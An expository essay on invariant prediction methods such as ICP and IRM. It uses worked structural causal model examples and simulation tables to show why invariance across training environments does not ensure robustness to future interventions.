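# Why invariance across a few training interventions does not guarantee robustness to all future interventions

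## Environments, interventions and the claim under test

Invariant prediction is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for building predictors that keep working when circumstances change. The methods need data from several environments. An environment is a setting for data collection, such as a hospital, a country or an experimental condition, with its own joint distribution of the inputs X and the target Y. Researchers look for a relation between X and Y that is invariant, meaning that it stays the same in every observed environment. They then infer that the relation will also hold in unobserved environments, but this inference can be wrong.

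*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates the approach with an example about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so an image classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's. The link between cows and pasture then varies between the two environments, which is a reason to distrust it, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does not use this difference because it minimises average error on the pooled data, without keeping track of which country each photograph came from.

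### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use this one:

X₁ = N₁
Y = X₁ + N_Y
X₂ = Y + N₂

The noise terms are independent of each other. For example, X₁ is the output of a heater, Y is the temperature of the room and X₂ is the reading on a thermometer, each measured as a deviation from its usual value. X₁ is the only parent (direct cause) of Y, and X₂ is a descendant of Y, meaning that Y influences it directly or indirectly. A variable's mechanism is its equation together with the distribution of its noise.

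An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. It can set a variable to a constant, as when someone puts the thermometer in ice water and X₂ no longer depends on the room's temperature. It can shift a variable, as when a badly fitted scale adds three degrees and X₂ = Y + 3 + N₂. It can also substitute a different mechanism, such as X₂ = −Y + N₂ for a thermometer with its scale upside down. None of these interventions changes the room's temperature, because the equation for Y stays the same. Each intervention yields a new joint distribution and therefore a new environment. The set of interventions that a claim of robustness is meant to cover is its intervention class, and much of the disagreement about invariance is about what belongs in that class.

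### Two strengths of invariance

Let N₁ and N_Y both have variance σ² and let N₂ have variance 1. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. Least-squares regression of the temperature on the available inputs then gives these results:

| Inputs used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Squared error, σ² = 10 | Squared error, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
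| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The thermometer predicts far better, but only the heater's coefficient is the same across environments. The heater is therefore invariant in the weaker sense, which requires the best regression function to be the same in every environment. The stronger sense requires the whole conditional distribution of the target to be the same. The heater doesn't meet this requirement, because at any fixed heater output the temperature has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

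Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the stronger sense. They call a set of inputs S invariant if Y = g(X_S, ε) in every environment, with the same function g, the same distribution of the noise ε, and noise independent of X_S. They prove that this is equivalent to any two environments having the same conditional distribution of Y given X_S at the input values where both distributions are well defined. The comparison therefore covers only the overlap of the supports, which is the range of input values that occur with positive probability in both environments.

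Their practical tests check only that the coefficients and the residual variance are equal across environments, which is less than the definition requires. In their example of why this matters, Y = X + N, where X and N are standard Gaussian. A second environment multiplies X by a random factor whose mean square is 1, such as one that is 0 or √2 with equal probability. Y has variance 2 in both environments, so a predictor that ignores X and always guesses the mean passes the weaker test. A test of the full distribution would reject this predictor, because Y is no longer Gaussian in the second environment.

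### What ICP and IRM compute

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced, tests every subset of the inputs for invariance. One version of the test fits a linear regression on all environments except one, predicts the target in the environment left out, and uses an F-test to check whether the prediction errors are larger than expected by chance. A faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across environments. ICP then reports the intersection of the subsets that passed.

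ICP reports the intersection of the subsets that pass, so its output contains only parents whenever the true set of parents passes. A test at level α wrongly rejects that set with probability at most α, so every reported variable is a parent with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires the parents to be invariant, and it doesn't determine how many of them ICP will find. With a single environment, for example, the empty set passes and ICP reports no variables. In 100 simulated scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method had error rates that reached 40% or more.

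A list of variables that is probably correct but may be empty is of little use for prediction. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, therefore still search over subsets, but from those that pass they choose the one with the lowest error on held-out data. ICP's guarantee about causes does not apply to this subset, and they acknowledge that it may contain variables that are not causes.

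Neither procedure suits images, since nobody expects a subset of the pixels to cause the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns a representation Φ of the inputs and an output layer w that takes Φ(X) as input. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total training error among those for which w is the best possible output layer in every training environment. With squared error, this requirement on w means that the mean of Y given Φ(X) must be the same in all environments, which is the weaker sense of invariance. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) still starts from the same pairing of a feature extractor with a classifier that must be optimal in every training environment.

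The exact problem is hard to optimise, so the practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty for each environment: the squared gradient of the error with respect to w. A gradient of zero means that no rescaling of the prediction would improve it in that environment. The heated room shows the penalty at work. For a linear representation Φ = aX₁ + bX₂ the gradient is twice

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b².

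This is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and b² are both zero. So b = 0, and then a is 0 or 1. The only predictors with zero penalty are therefore the constant prediction and the heater, and the heater has the lower training error. Two environments were enough to rule out the thermometer, although it predicts more than ten times as accurately as the heater in both. The argument does not extend to nonlinear representations, which offer many more ways to reduce the penalty.

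### Why causes should predict stably

The idea that causal relations stay the same under outside changes is much older than these methods. Bühlmann's lecture slides, *Inhomogenous large-scale data*, trace it to the economist Haavelmo in 1944, and later writers call it autonomy or modularity. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues explain the intuition that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on what one feeds into it. In a structural causal model, this is true almost by definition. Y given its parents has the same distribution in every environment if no intervention changes the equation for Y and there is no hidden common cause (an unobserved variable that influences both an input and the target).

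Bühlmann remarks that this step, from causes to invariance, had long been known, and that the new thing about ICP was to infer causes from invariance.

A theorem also supports using causes for prediction. The worst-case error of a predictor f is the largest value of E[(Y − f(X))²] over the intervention class. If there is no hidden common cause, the target's mechanism stays fixed, and the class contains all interventions on the inputs, then no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the causal predictor, which applies the target's structural function to its parents and averages over the noise. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general version for any set of inputs whose relation to the target actually stays the same in all the environments considered.

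The proof starts with any rival predictor f and any environment Q in the class. A second environment keeps the joint distribution of Y and its parents from Q but draws all the other inputs independently of them. An intervention on the inputs can produce this environment, so it is also in the class. There the other inputs carry no information about Y, so f cannot have lower error than the causal predictor, whose error is the same as in Q. The worst-case error of f is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's error in Q. This holds for every Q in the class, so the worst-case error of f is at least as large as the causal predictor's worst-case error.

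In the heated room, the temperature can be predicted from the heater alone or by a regression on both heater and thermometer. Fitted at σ² = 10, the regression has a mean squared error of 0.91, against 10 for the heater alone. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an intervention that sets the thermometer reading, X₂, to one million. The regression is then off by roughly 909,000 degrees, for a squared error of about 8 × 10¹¹, while the mean squared error for the heater alone is still 10.

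It makes sense to use the thermometer as a predictor if you are certain that no one will ever touch it. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) formalize this trade-off in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. A predictor with the lowest worst-case error over one class of interventions on the inputs does at least as well as the causal predictor, in the worst case, over any part of that class. But it can do worse than the causal predictor if some of the interventions that occur fall outside the class. The causal predictor is therefore the cautious choice for people who don't know which inputs future interventions will change.

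### From the observed environments to all of them

The theorem assumes that the parents are known and the intervention class is fixed. A researcher with a dataset has only a finite set of training environments, E. Even unlimited data from these environments can establish only that a relation is the same throughout E. The robustness claim is that the relation is the same throughout a larger set, F, most of which nobody has observed. This does not follow from invariance across E. In Bühlmann's example, the data come from ten countries, and F includes many others. More observations from the same ten countries would make it more certain that the relation is the same across those ten, but would add no evidence about the others.

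Rojas-Carulla and colleagues list the two statements as separate assumptions. They point out that training data can be used to test invariance across the training tasks but not in the new task, and they doubt that anyone can say anything nontrivial about an unseen task without an assumption of the second kind. Several sets of inputs may pass in training when only some of them would pass later, and the training data cannot be used to identify which ones. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes the same difficulty for IRM, where the data come only from the training environments but the solution has to be robust in all environments, including some with very different distributions.

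The inference becomes valid with the right added premise, as the proponents of IRM explicitly acknowledge. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) separates the algorithm that finds invariance across the training environments from the study of the assumptions that extend it to the rest. Arjovsky and colleagues prove one such result for linear models. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, invariance in training implies invariance everywhere if there are at least d − r + d/r training environments and they are sufficiently varied. For ten inputs and rank two, that makes 13 environments. They report that they tried to formulate a nonlinear counterpart but could not prove one.

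### Two models, one set of data

Two models are enough to show that a premise is missing. Let M and M′ be structural causal models that produce the same distribution in every training environment, which makes them observationally equivalent. Suppose that under some new intervention their distributions differ so much that no single predictor does well in both. Any learning method receives the same data from M as from M′, so it returns the same predictor and does badly in at least one of them under that intervention. More data would not help, because the argument holds even when the training distributions are known exactly. A quantity is identifiable, meaning that unlimited training data would determine it, only if it is the same in all observationally equivalent models.

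Christiansen and colleagues build their definition of generalisation on this idea. A training distribution admits generalisation to an intervention class if, for every margin ε > 0, there is one function whose worst-case error is within ε of the best achievable in every model that could have produced that distribution. This requires the models to share a predictor, which is a weaker condition than requiring them to be the same. Two models may imply different behaviour for a thermometer after a repair and still share the heater rule as a predictor, in which case the difference does not prevent generalisation.

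The argument does not prove that a given predictor will fail. M may be the true model, and a physicist or biologist may have excellent reasons to dismiss M′, but those reasons must come from outside the training data.

### When the target's own mechanism changes

The simplest counterexample has one input. Let Y = X₁ + N, where X₁ and N are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The training environments change only X₁, for instance by running the heater at a higher average output. X₁ is the causal predictor, and there is no hidden common cause. The conditional distribution of Y given X₁ is the same in all environments, and the error is 1 in each.

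A new intervention then changes the target's equation to Y = −X₁ + N, with X₁ back at mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction error becomes Y − X₁ = −2X₁ + N. Its mean square rises from 1 to 4 + 1 = 5, even though the predictor was invariant in every environment examined earlier.

In model M, the device is a plain heater. In M′, it is a reversible heat pump with a switch for heating and cooling, which was set to heating in every training environment, so the records from the two rooms are identical. The new intervention turns the switch, which does nothing in M and reverses the sign of the equation in M′. For any predictor f(X₁), the error in excess of the unavoidable noise is then E[(f − X₁)²] in M and E[(f + X₁)²] in M′. The average of the two is E[f²] + E[X₁²], which is at least 1, so the excess is at least 1 in one of the models. Always predicting zero minimizes the worst-case error and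 gives a total error of 2 in both models.

Other changes to the target's mechanism do less damage. If opening a window lowers the temperature by c degrees, the error of the predictor X₁ becomes 1 + c². If only the noise variance changes, to v, the error becomes v, but X₁ is still the best available predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow interventions that change the noise variance within a finite range, provided that the mean of Y given its parents stays the same and the causal graph still has no cycles. They rule out arbitrary changes to the equation for Y because, they argue, these make prediction impossible. Peters and colleagues, in their main results, exclude all interventions on the target, and so do Christiansen and colleagues.

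Researchers usually justify this exclusion by knowing how the environments arose. In the gene-deletion experiments that Peters and colleagues analyse, the biologists know whether they deleted the target gene. When researchers lack such knowledge, Peters and colleagues suggest assuming that at most V of the training environments involved an intervention on the target, and accepting a set of inputs if leaving out some choice of V environments makes it invariant across the rest. If ICP runs without this precaution on data where the target's mechanism did change, the true parents will tend to fail the test. Bühlmann says the procedure then usually makes no causal claims, which he describes as conservative. Peters and colleagues are a little more guarded, since some other set may happen to pass. None of this helps if the target's mechanism first changes after training, as it did with the heat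 pump.

The heat pump is a weak objection to invariant prediction, because the method was never meant to be robust to a change in the target's own equation. The cases that follow therefore assume that the target's mechanism stays fixed, both in training and afterwards. The guarantee still fails, because the theorem applies to the causal predictor, but the training data can only show that a predictor is invariant across the training environments. If the training environments of the heated room had differed only in the heater's output, the regression on heater and thermometer together would have passed every test of invariance, with a far smaller error than the regression on the heater alone.

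## An effect of the target that no training intervention disturbed

Take the heated room again, where a heater with output X₁ gives a temperature of Y = X₁ + N_Y and the thermometer reads X₂ = Y + N₂. All variables are Gaussian with mean 0, and both noise terms have variance 1 in every environment. The two training environments differ only in the heater, whose output has variance 1 in one and variance 4 in the other. Nobody touches the thermometer. There are four possible input sets, and this is the best prediction from each:

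| Inputs used | Best prediction, variance 1 | Best prediction, variance 4 | Squared errors | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | no |
| X₂ | (2/3)X₂ | (5/6)X₂ | 0.67 and 0.83 | no |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 and 1 | yes |
| X₁ and X₂ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes |

The empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, though it would pass under the weaker sense of invariance because the mean of Y is 0 in both environments. The thermometer alone fails because its slope changes. The heater alone passes, as the full set of Y's parents must. But the heater and thermometer together also pass, because they give two estimates of the temperature with independent errors of variance 1. The best prediction is the average of the two, and its error variance is 1/2 however much the heater's output varies.

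The most accurate invariant predictor is therefore (X₁ + X₂)/2, which relies on an effect of the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' rule, which takes the passing subset with the lowest error, would select it. So would IRM. For a linear representation aX₁ + bX₂ and a heater variance of s, the gradient in IRM's penalty is twice

s(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(2b − 1).

This is zero at both s = 1 and s = 4 only if both products are zero. Of these solutions, a = b = 1/2 has the lowest training error. IRM could rule out the thermometer in the earlier version of the room because the variance of N_Y changed there along with the heater's. Here, IRM arrives at the same predictor as ERM with a linear model.

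Suppose that the thermometer sticks at 10 while X₁ has variance 1. The prediction becomes (X₁ + 10)/2 and its error is X₁/2 + N_Y − 5, with a mean square of 0.25 + 1 + 25 = 26.25. Predicting from the heater alone still gives a mean squared error of 1.

Smaller faults do less harm. If the thermometer reads c degrees too high, the average has an error of 0.5 + c²/4, which is better than the heater alone as long as c is below about 1.4. Using the thermometer is a mistake only if the intervention class contains large disturbances of it. *Stable blankets* are the most informative input sets that remain safe under a given set of interventions, so they leave out only the children of Y that some intervention disturbs directly, and the descendants of those children, as *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) explains.

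### A second model with the same data

Call the model above M. The following model M′ has the same joint distribution in both training environments:

X₂ = X₁ + V, where V has variance 2
Y = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + U, where U has variance 1/2

In M′, X₂ could be a second heater that roughly follows the first and is also a cause of the temperature. If X₂ then sticks at 10, the average of X₁ and X₂ still has an error of 0.5, but the error of X₁ alone rises to 25.75.

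No single predictor does well in both models. With X₂ fixed at 10, the best prediction is X₁ in M and (X₁ + 10)/2 in M′. The mean squared difference between these predictions is 25.25, so any predictor has an excess error of at least a quarter of that, about 6.3, in at least one of the models.

One more training environment, with extra noise in X₂, would be enough to tell M from M′. In M, if the noise raises the variance of N₂ to 4, the best prediction becomes 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂, so the pair {X₁, X₂} fails the test. In M′, the pair still passes and {X₁} fails.

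### Finding causes and choosing a predictor

ICP's intersection here is {X₁}, which is correct in both models because X₁ is the only parent of Y in M and one of its two parents in M′. But this result shows only that X₁ is a cause of Y, not that it is the only cause or that every set that passed is safe for prediction.

Environments can be ideal for ICP and still leave this problem unsolved. Peters and colleagues prove that one intervention on a single parent can be enough for ICP to find all the parents in a linear Gaussian model. Every other parent must directly influence that parent, it must influence none of them, and the coefficients must not take special values. The heated room meets these conditions. Peters and colleagues add that intervening on a descendant only rules it out as a parent.

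The opposite happens if the environments disturb the thermometer and leave the heater alone. Let X₁ have variance 1 in both environments and let N₂ have variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. The temperature then has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes and ICP reports nothing. Yet the most accurate invariant predictor is now X₁, the causal predictor. The third row of this table gives X₁ and N₂ variance 4 in the second environment:

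| What the environments change | Sets that pass | ICP reports | Most accurate invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| heater only | {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 |
| thermometer only | the empty set and {X₁} | nothing | X₁ |
| both | {X₁} | X₁ | X₁ |

### What the environments must change

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves a general version of the third row. Assume that no environment changes the target's mechanism and that there is no hidden common cause. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain every parent of Y and no descendant of Y, provided that the environments meet two conditions:

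- *Descendant activation:* for every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between some two environments.
- *Parent activation:* the same is true of every set that omits a parent of Y.

Half of the proof needs neither condition, because Y is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents. If wall colour and temperature have no effect on each other, then the heater and the colour together pass the test. The other half follows immediately, because the two conditions assume that all remaining sets fail. Patel acknowledges that the conditions do not follow from anything weaker about the graph. The theorem is still useful for separating two demands that researchers often combine when they vaguely call for "sufficiently diverse" environments.

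When both conditions hold, every invariant set gives the causal predictor, because any non-descendants it includes besides the parents add no information about Y. The worst-case guarantee for arbitrary interventions on the inputs therefore applies again. Parent activation alone is enough for ICP to find all the parents, because every invariant set then contains them. With descendant activation alone, no invariant set can predict better than the parents, so choosing the most accurate one gives the causal predictor.

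To meet the conditions, Patel suggests two kinds of intervention. For each descendant of Y, some environment should intervene on a mechanism along a directed path from Y to that descendant. For each parent, some environment should shift the parent's distribution given the other parents, in a way that the effects of the shift don't cancel. The second suggestion is too weak, because another variable can stand in for a parent. Suppose that a thermostat setting X₀ controls the heater X₁, which is the only parent, with X₁ = X₀ + N₁ and N₁ of variance 1, and that the environments change only the distribution of X₀. The heater's distribution shifts, as the suggestion requires, but {X₀} is invariant, with an error of 2, even though it omits the heater.

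Peters and colleagues give stronger designs for linear Gaussian models. In one, separate experiments fix each variable other than Y at a value different from its usual mean. In another, a single new environment rescales the noise of every input by independent random factors. Both designs disturb every descendant of Y.

### Why ICP may report nothing

ICP returns the empty set in the thermostat example because {X₀} and {X₁} both pass but have no member in common. It also does so whenever the empty set itself passes. According to *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020), the graph implies that the empty set is stable exactly when no environment intervenes on an ancestor of Y (a variable that influences Y directly or indirectly).

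*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) derives a formula for what ICP can find with unlimited data. ICP reports a parent of Y only if the environments act directly on that parent, or on some ancestor of Y that the parent directly causes. The formula assumes that the data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies. More environments can add variables to ICP's output but can't remove correct ones, so an empty result means that the environments changed too little to tell whether any of the inputs cause Y.

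Mogensen and colleagues propose a method that reports more, called invariant ancestry search. It finds the minimal invariant sets, those with no invariant proper subset, and reports their union. In the thermostat example the union is {X₀, X₁}. They prove that the union contains only ancestors of Y and, if there are no hidden variables, is invariant. In the original room the method would report only the heater, since {X₁, X₂} is not minimal. That is safe if M is true, but if M′ is true it leaves out a parent, and the resulting predictor does badly when someone changes X₂.

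The larger output also depends more on the quality of the test. Suppose the sample is too small to distinguish the thermometer's slopes of 2/3 and 5/6, so the test wrongly accepts {X₂}. ICP then intersects {X₁} with {X₂} and reports nothing, while invariant ancestry search wrongly reports the thermometer as an ancestor. Mogensen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in data on gene deletions in yeast. Invariant ancestry search predicted 23 pairs of an ancestor gene and a target gene, and held-out deletions confirmed 7 of them. ICP had predicted 8 pairs, and 6 were correct by the same criterion.

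### Conditions in other work on invariant regression

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, separate the same two tasks. To find only some of the parents, they test for each variable whether any set without it is invariant, which doesn't require assuming that the environments reveal all the parents. To find all of them, they look for a set with low prediction error and stable regression results. This requires an identification condition, namely that any set containing an input correlated with the target's noise has regression coefficients or an error that differ between at least two environments.

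This condition is close to descendant activation. It doesn't require interventions on the parents, because a stand-in such as the thermostat predicts less accurately than the parent it replaces, and the search for low error eliminates it. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage over the recipes of Peters and colleagues, and for their purpose it is. But selecting for accuracy cannot eliminate an undisturbed descendant. In their first example, the target has parents X₁ and X₃ and a child X₄, and X₂ causes X₃. The environments disturb X₁ and X₂. Six sets of variables are invariant, and three of them contain X₄. Zhang and colleagues note that {X₁, X₃} predicts better than {X₁, X₂}, but {X₁, X₃, X₄} is also on their list of invariant sets and predicts better than either, so the example violates the condition.

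Comparing the error as well as the coefficients sometimes helps. In another of their examples, the slope on a child of the target is 1/2 in both environments, but the error is 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. An earlier condition by Fan and colleagues compares only coefficients, so it would accept this child. In the heated room example, neither comparison helps, because the coefficients and the error of {X₁, X₂} are constant across environments.

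Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, change the definition of the set they are looking for. It excludes variables that can look invariant without belonging to the target's mechanism, such as downstream readouts in biology or variables recorded after the outcome in economics. Finding that set in the data also requires conditions. Omitting true predictors must change the mean or variance of what remains unexplained, adding spurious ones must introduce an association that varies between environments, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for omitted ones. For the thermometer, the relevant association is measured by its squared dependence on Y divided by its noise variance. This equals 1 in both environments, so their sufficient condition is not met and the identification result does not apply to the room.

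### Errors of invariance tests in finite samples

All of this assumes that researchers know which sets are invariant. In practice they test for invariance, and a test may accept a set that is not invariant or reject the true parents.

Some false acceptances persist even with unlimited data. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb give an example for the faster version of ICP, which fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals across environments. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = X₁ + U. The variances of X₁ and U are 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in the other. The slope of Y on X₂ is then 1/5 in the first environment and 4/5 in the second, so {X₂} is not invariant. But the pooled slope is 1/2, and the residuals have the same distribution in both environments. ICP therefore accepts both {X₁} and {X₂}, and reports no causes. The slower version, which predicts each environment from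 the others, would detect the difference.

Rejecting the parents is worse for ICP because its guarantee depends on accepting them. Patel measured how often this happens in simulations with ten inputs, five environments and 2,000 observations. The type I error is how often a test rejects a set that is invariant, here the true parents, and it should be 0.05. Power is how often the test rejects a set that is not invariant.

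| Test design | Type I error, linear mechanism | Type I error, saturating mechanism | Power against the parents plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare residuals among cases with similar predictions | 0.493 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible regression, grouping by similar inputs | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

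One plausible design rejected the true parents about half the time, and another rejected them every time. Interventions move the inputs into different ranges, so a test can falsely detect a change in the relation between inputs and target. For example, two cases with the same predicted value may have quite different inputs. The generalised covariance measure, a general test of conditional independence, requires estimating from the inputs which environment a case came from. After strong interventions, which are also the ones that make invariance informative, the inputs almost determine the environment, and the method's error bounds no longer hold.

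Patel used the design in the last row to try to recover four parents from among 1,000 inputs. At 1,000 observations, ICP's intersection rule returned an average of 0.38 false causes per run, so the test must sometimes have rejected the true parents. At 2,000 observations it returned none. These figures are rough because each sample size had only eight runs.

A further experiment at 2,000 observations varied how much the environments disturbed the parents. The overlap between the reported and true parents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 when every environment after the first disturbed all the parents, 0.15 when each parent was disturbed in only one environment, and 0.03 when no parent was disturbed. False causes stayed at or below 0.12 per run, so the output shrank towards the empty set, as the theory predicts. Patel ran no matching experiment for descendants. The simulated environments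 after the first always disturb the target's children.

The test's low power in the last row of the table matters more for prediction than for finding causes. Patel accepts it because the search tries small sets first, so it reaches the parents before any larger set that contains them. That order doesn't protect someone who wants the most accurate invariant predictor. In 72% of runs the test accepted the parents plus a descendant, even though the environments had disturbed that descendant, and a rule that favours accuracy would tend to prefer this set to the parents alone.

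## Effects that cancel in training, and guarantees for interventions from the same source

The thermometer in the heated room passed every test of invariance because no training environment disturbed it. A predictor can also pass when the environments do disturb the mechanisms it depends on, if the effects of the disturbance cancel. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, give an example with three inputs:

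X₁ = N₁
X₂ = X₁ + N₂
X₃ = aX₁ + bX₂ + N₃
Y = X₂ + X₃ + N_Y

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ and X₃ are the parents of Y, and Y has no descendants. The interventions change a and b, so they affect only the mechanism of X₃.

Predicting Y from X₂ alone requires estimating X₃, which depends on X₁. Given X₂, the best estimate of X₁ is X₂/2, with error variance 1/2. The distribution of Y given X₂ is therefore Gaussian, with mean (1 + b + a/2)X₂ and variance 2 + a²/2.

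In two training environments with (a, b) = (−2, 1) and (2, −1), the mean is X₂ and the variance is 4, so {X₂} passes even a test of the full conditional distribution. This happens because the covariance of X₂ and X₃, a + 2b, is zero in both environments. The direct effect of X₂ on X₃ cancels the contribution to the covariance through X₁.

For {X₂} to pass in the way Parulekar and colleagues intend, the cancelling condition has to be a = −2b. They mistakenly give it as a = −b, which makes X₁ uncorrelated with X₃ but leaves the mean of Y given X₂ as (1 + b/2)X₂, which changes with b.

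Suppose a later intervention sets (a, b) = (2, 1). Then X₃ = 3X₁ + N₂ + N₃. The predictor X₂ has error X₃ + N_Y, with a mean square of 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The predictor X₂ + X₃ still has a mean squared error of 1.

### Which selection rules fail

Five of the eight input sets are invariant across the two training environments:

| Inputs used | Best prediction in training | Squared error in training | Squared error of the same prediction under (2, 1) |
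|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 | 22 |
| X₂ | X₂ | 4 | 12 |
| X₃ | X₃ | 3 | 3 |
| X₂ and X₃ | X₂ + X₃ | 1 | 1 |
| all three | X₂ + X₃ | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows that a predictor can lose its invariance without losing accuracy. Under (2, 1) the best coefficient on X₃ rises to about 1.36, but the old prediction's error is X₂ + N_Y, and this intervention changes neither term.

ICP selects no inputs here because the empty set passes its invariance test. Choosing the invariant set with the lowest error gives {X₂, X₃}, which is correct. That rule is safe whenever the target has no descendants, because no other input can then improve on the parents. Parulekar and colleagues point out that ERM with a linear model is already invariant in this situation, so the example gives no reason to prefer either IRM or ERM. It does show that an invariant set can be unsafe and that preferring smaller sets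 can be a mistake.

The danger becomes more practical with a third training environment, in which X₁ and N₂ have variance 4 and (a, b) = (−1, 1/2). X₂ and X₃ are again uncorrelated, and Y given X₂ again has mean X₂ and variance 4. But the variance of Y is now 12 instead of 6, so the empty set is not invariant, and {X₃} is not invariant for a similar reason. ICP then reports X₂, and so does invariant ancestry search, because {X₂} is the only minimal invariant set. X₂ is indeed a cause of Y, but a predictor built on it will still have an error of 12 under (2, 1).

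### Cancellation among the target's effects

The lowest-error rule is vulnerable when the cancellation happens downstream of the target. Return to the heated room, with Y = X₁ + N_Y and a thermometer X₂ = Y + N₂, and add a display that combines the thermometer's reading with a direct measurement of the temperature:

D = αX₂ + βY + N_D

Let X₁, N_Y and N_D have variance 1. There are three training environments:

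| Variance of N₂ | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Substituting for X₂ gives D = (α + β)Y + αN₂ + N_D. In all three environments the coefficient on Y is 1 and the total noise has variance 2, so the changes to the display can be detected only by comparing it with the thermometer. No set of predictors that contains the thermometer is invariant. The most accurate invariant predictor is (2X₁ + D)/3, with an error of 2/3, compared with 1 for the heater alone. If somebody later rewires the display so that α = 1 and β = −3, the error of this predictor rises to 4, while the error using the heater alone stays at 1.

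These environments follow Patel's recipe for descendants, which requires an intervention somewhere on a path from Y to each descendant. The recipe works only if the effects of the interventions appear in the data.

### Faithfulness

Researchers usually exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that the distribution contains no independences except those the causal graph implies. In the example of Parulekar and colleagues, the graph has an arrow from X₂ to X₃, so it does not imply that they are independent. Their covariance is zero only because of the values of a and b.

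Peters and colleagues and Mogensen and colleagues rely on assumptions of this kind for their results on what ICP can find. Patel's activation conditions directly require the relevant changes to be visible.

Faithfulness within each environment is not enough, because the changes between environments can also offset each other. Suppose that (a, b) is (1, 2) in one environment and (−1, 3) in the other. Both distributions are faithful to the graph, because the only independence in either is the one the graph implies, between X₁ and Y given X₂ and X₃. Yet Y given X₂ has mean 3.5X₂ and variance 2.5 in both environments, so {X₂} passes the invariance test. To exclude this case, an assumption must cover invariances as well as independences. It must require that any relation that stays the same across environments does so as a consequence of the graph and the location of the interventions. Parulekar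 and colleagues call this interventional faithfulness and note that algorithms that infer a causal graph from invariances need some version of it.

The original two environments show that the assumption cannot be tested. The joint distribution of X₂, X₃ and Y is identical in both, and only the relation of X₁ to the other variables changes. The data therefore exactly fit a model M′ in which X₂ and X₃ are independent causes of Y, and X₁ is an effect of X₂ and X₃. In M′, X₁ = X₂/2 − X₃/3 + noise in the first environment and X₁ = X₂/2 + X₃/3 + noise in the second. The graph of M′ explains all five invariant sets. A researcher who insists that every invariance has a structural explanation would accept M′ and reject the true model, and would then have no reason to distrust {X₂}.

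The two models share a good predictor, X₂ + X₃, so under Christiansen and colleagues' definition, the models' disagreement about X₁ doesn't rule out generalisation to changes in a and b.

### How rare is cancellation?

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation almost never happens. The condition a + 2b = 0 describes a line in the plane of possible values, and a line has no area, so values drawn from any continuous distribution fall on it with probability zero. {X₂} is just as unlikely to be invariant across two environments, because given the first pair (a, b), the only different pair that leaves it invariant is (−a, a + b).

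The argument extends to larger linear Gaussian models because each violation corresponds to a polynomial equation in the parameters, and the solutions of a non-trivial polynomial equation have zero volume. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) works through this argument for a model with two variables, using a version of faithfulness about how the distributions differ between environments.

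But real parameters need not be random draws. *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019) mentions systems deliberately designed to balance several causal pathways. A thermostat is such a system. Let O be the outdoor temperature, H = −O + N_H the heater's output, and Y = O + H + N_Y the room's temperature, all as deviations from their usual values. Then Y = N_H + N_Y, which doesn't depend on O. However much the weather varies between training environments, {O} passes the invariance test, and the best prediction of Y from O is always 0. If both noise terms have variance 1, the mean squared error of this prediction is 2. If the thermostat breaks and H stays at 0, then Y = O + N_Y. If the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the same prediction now has a mean squared error of 101.

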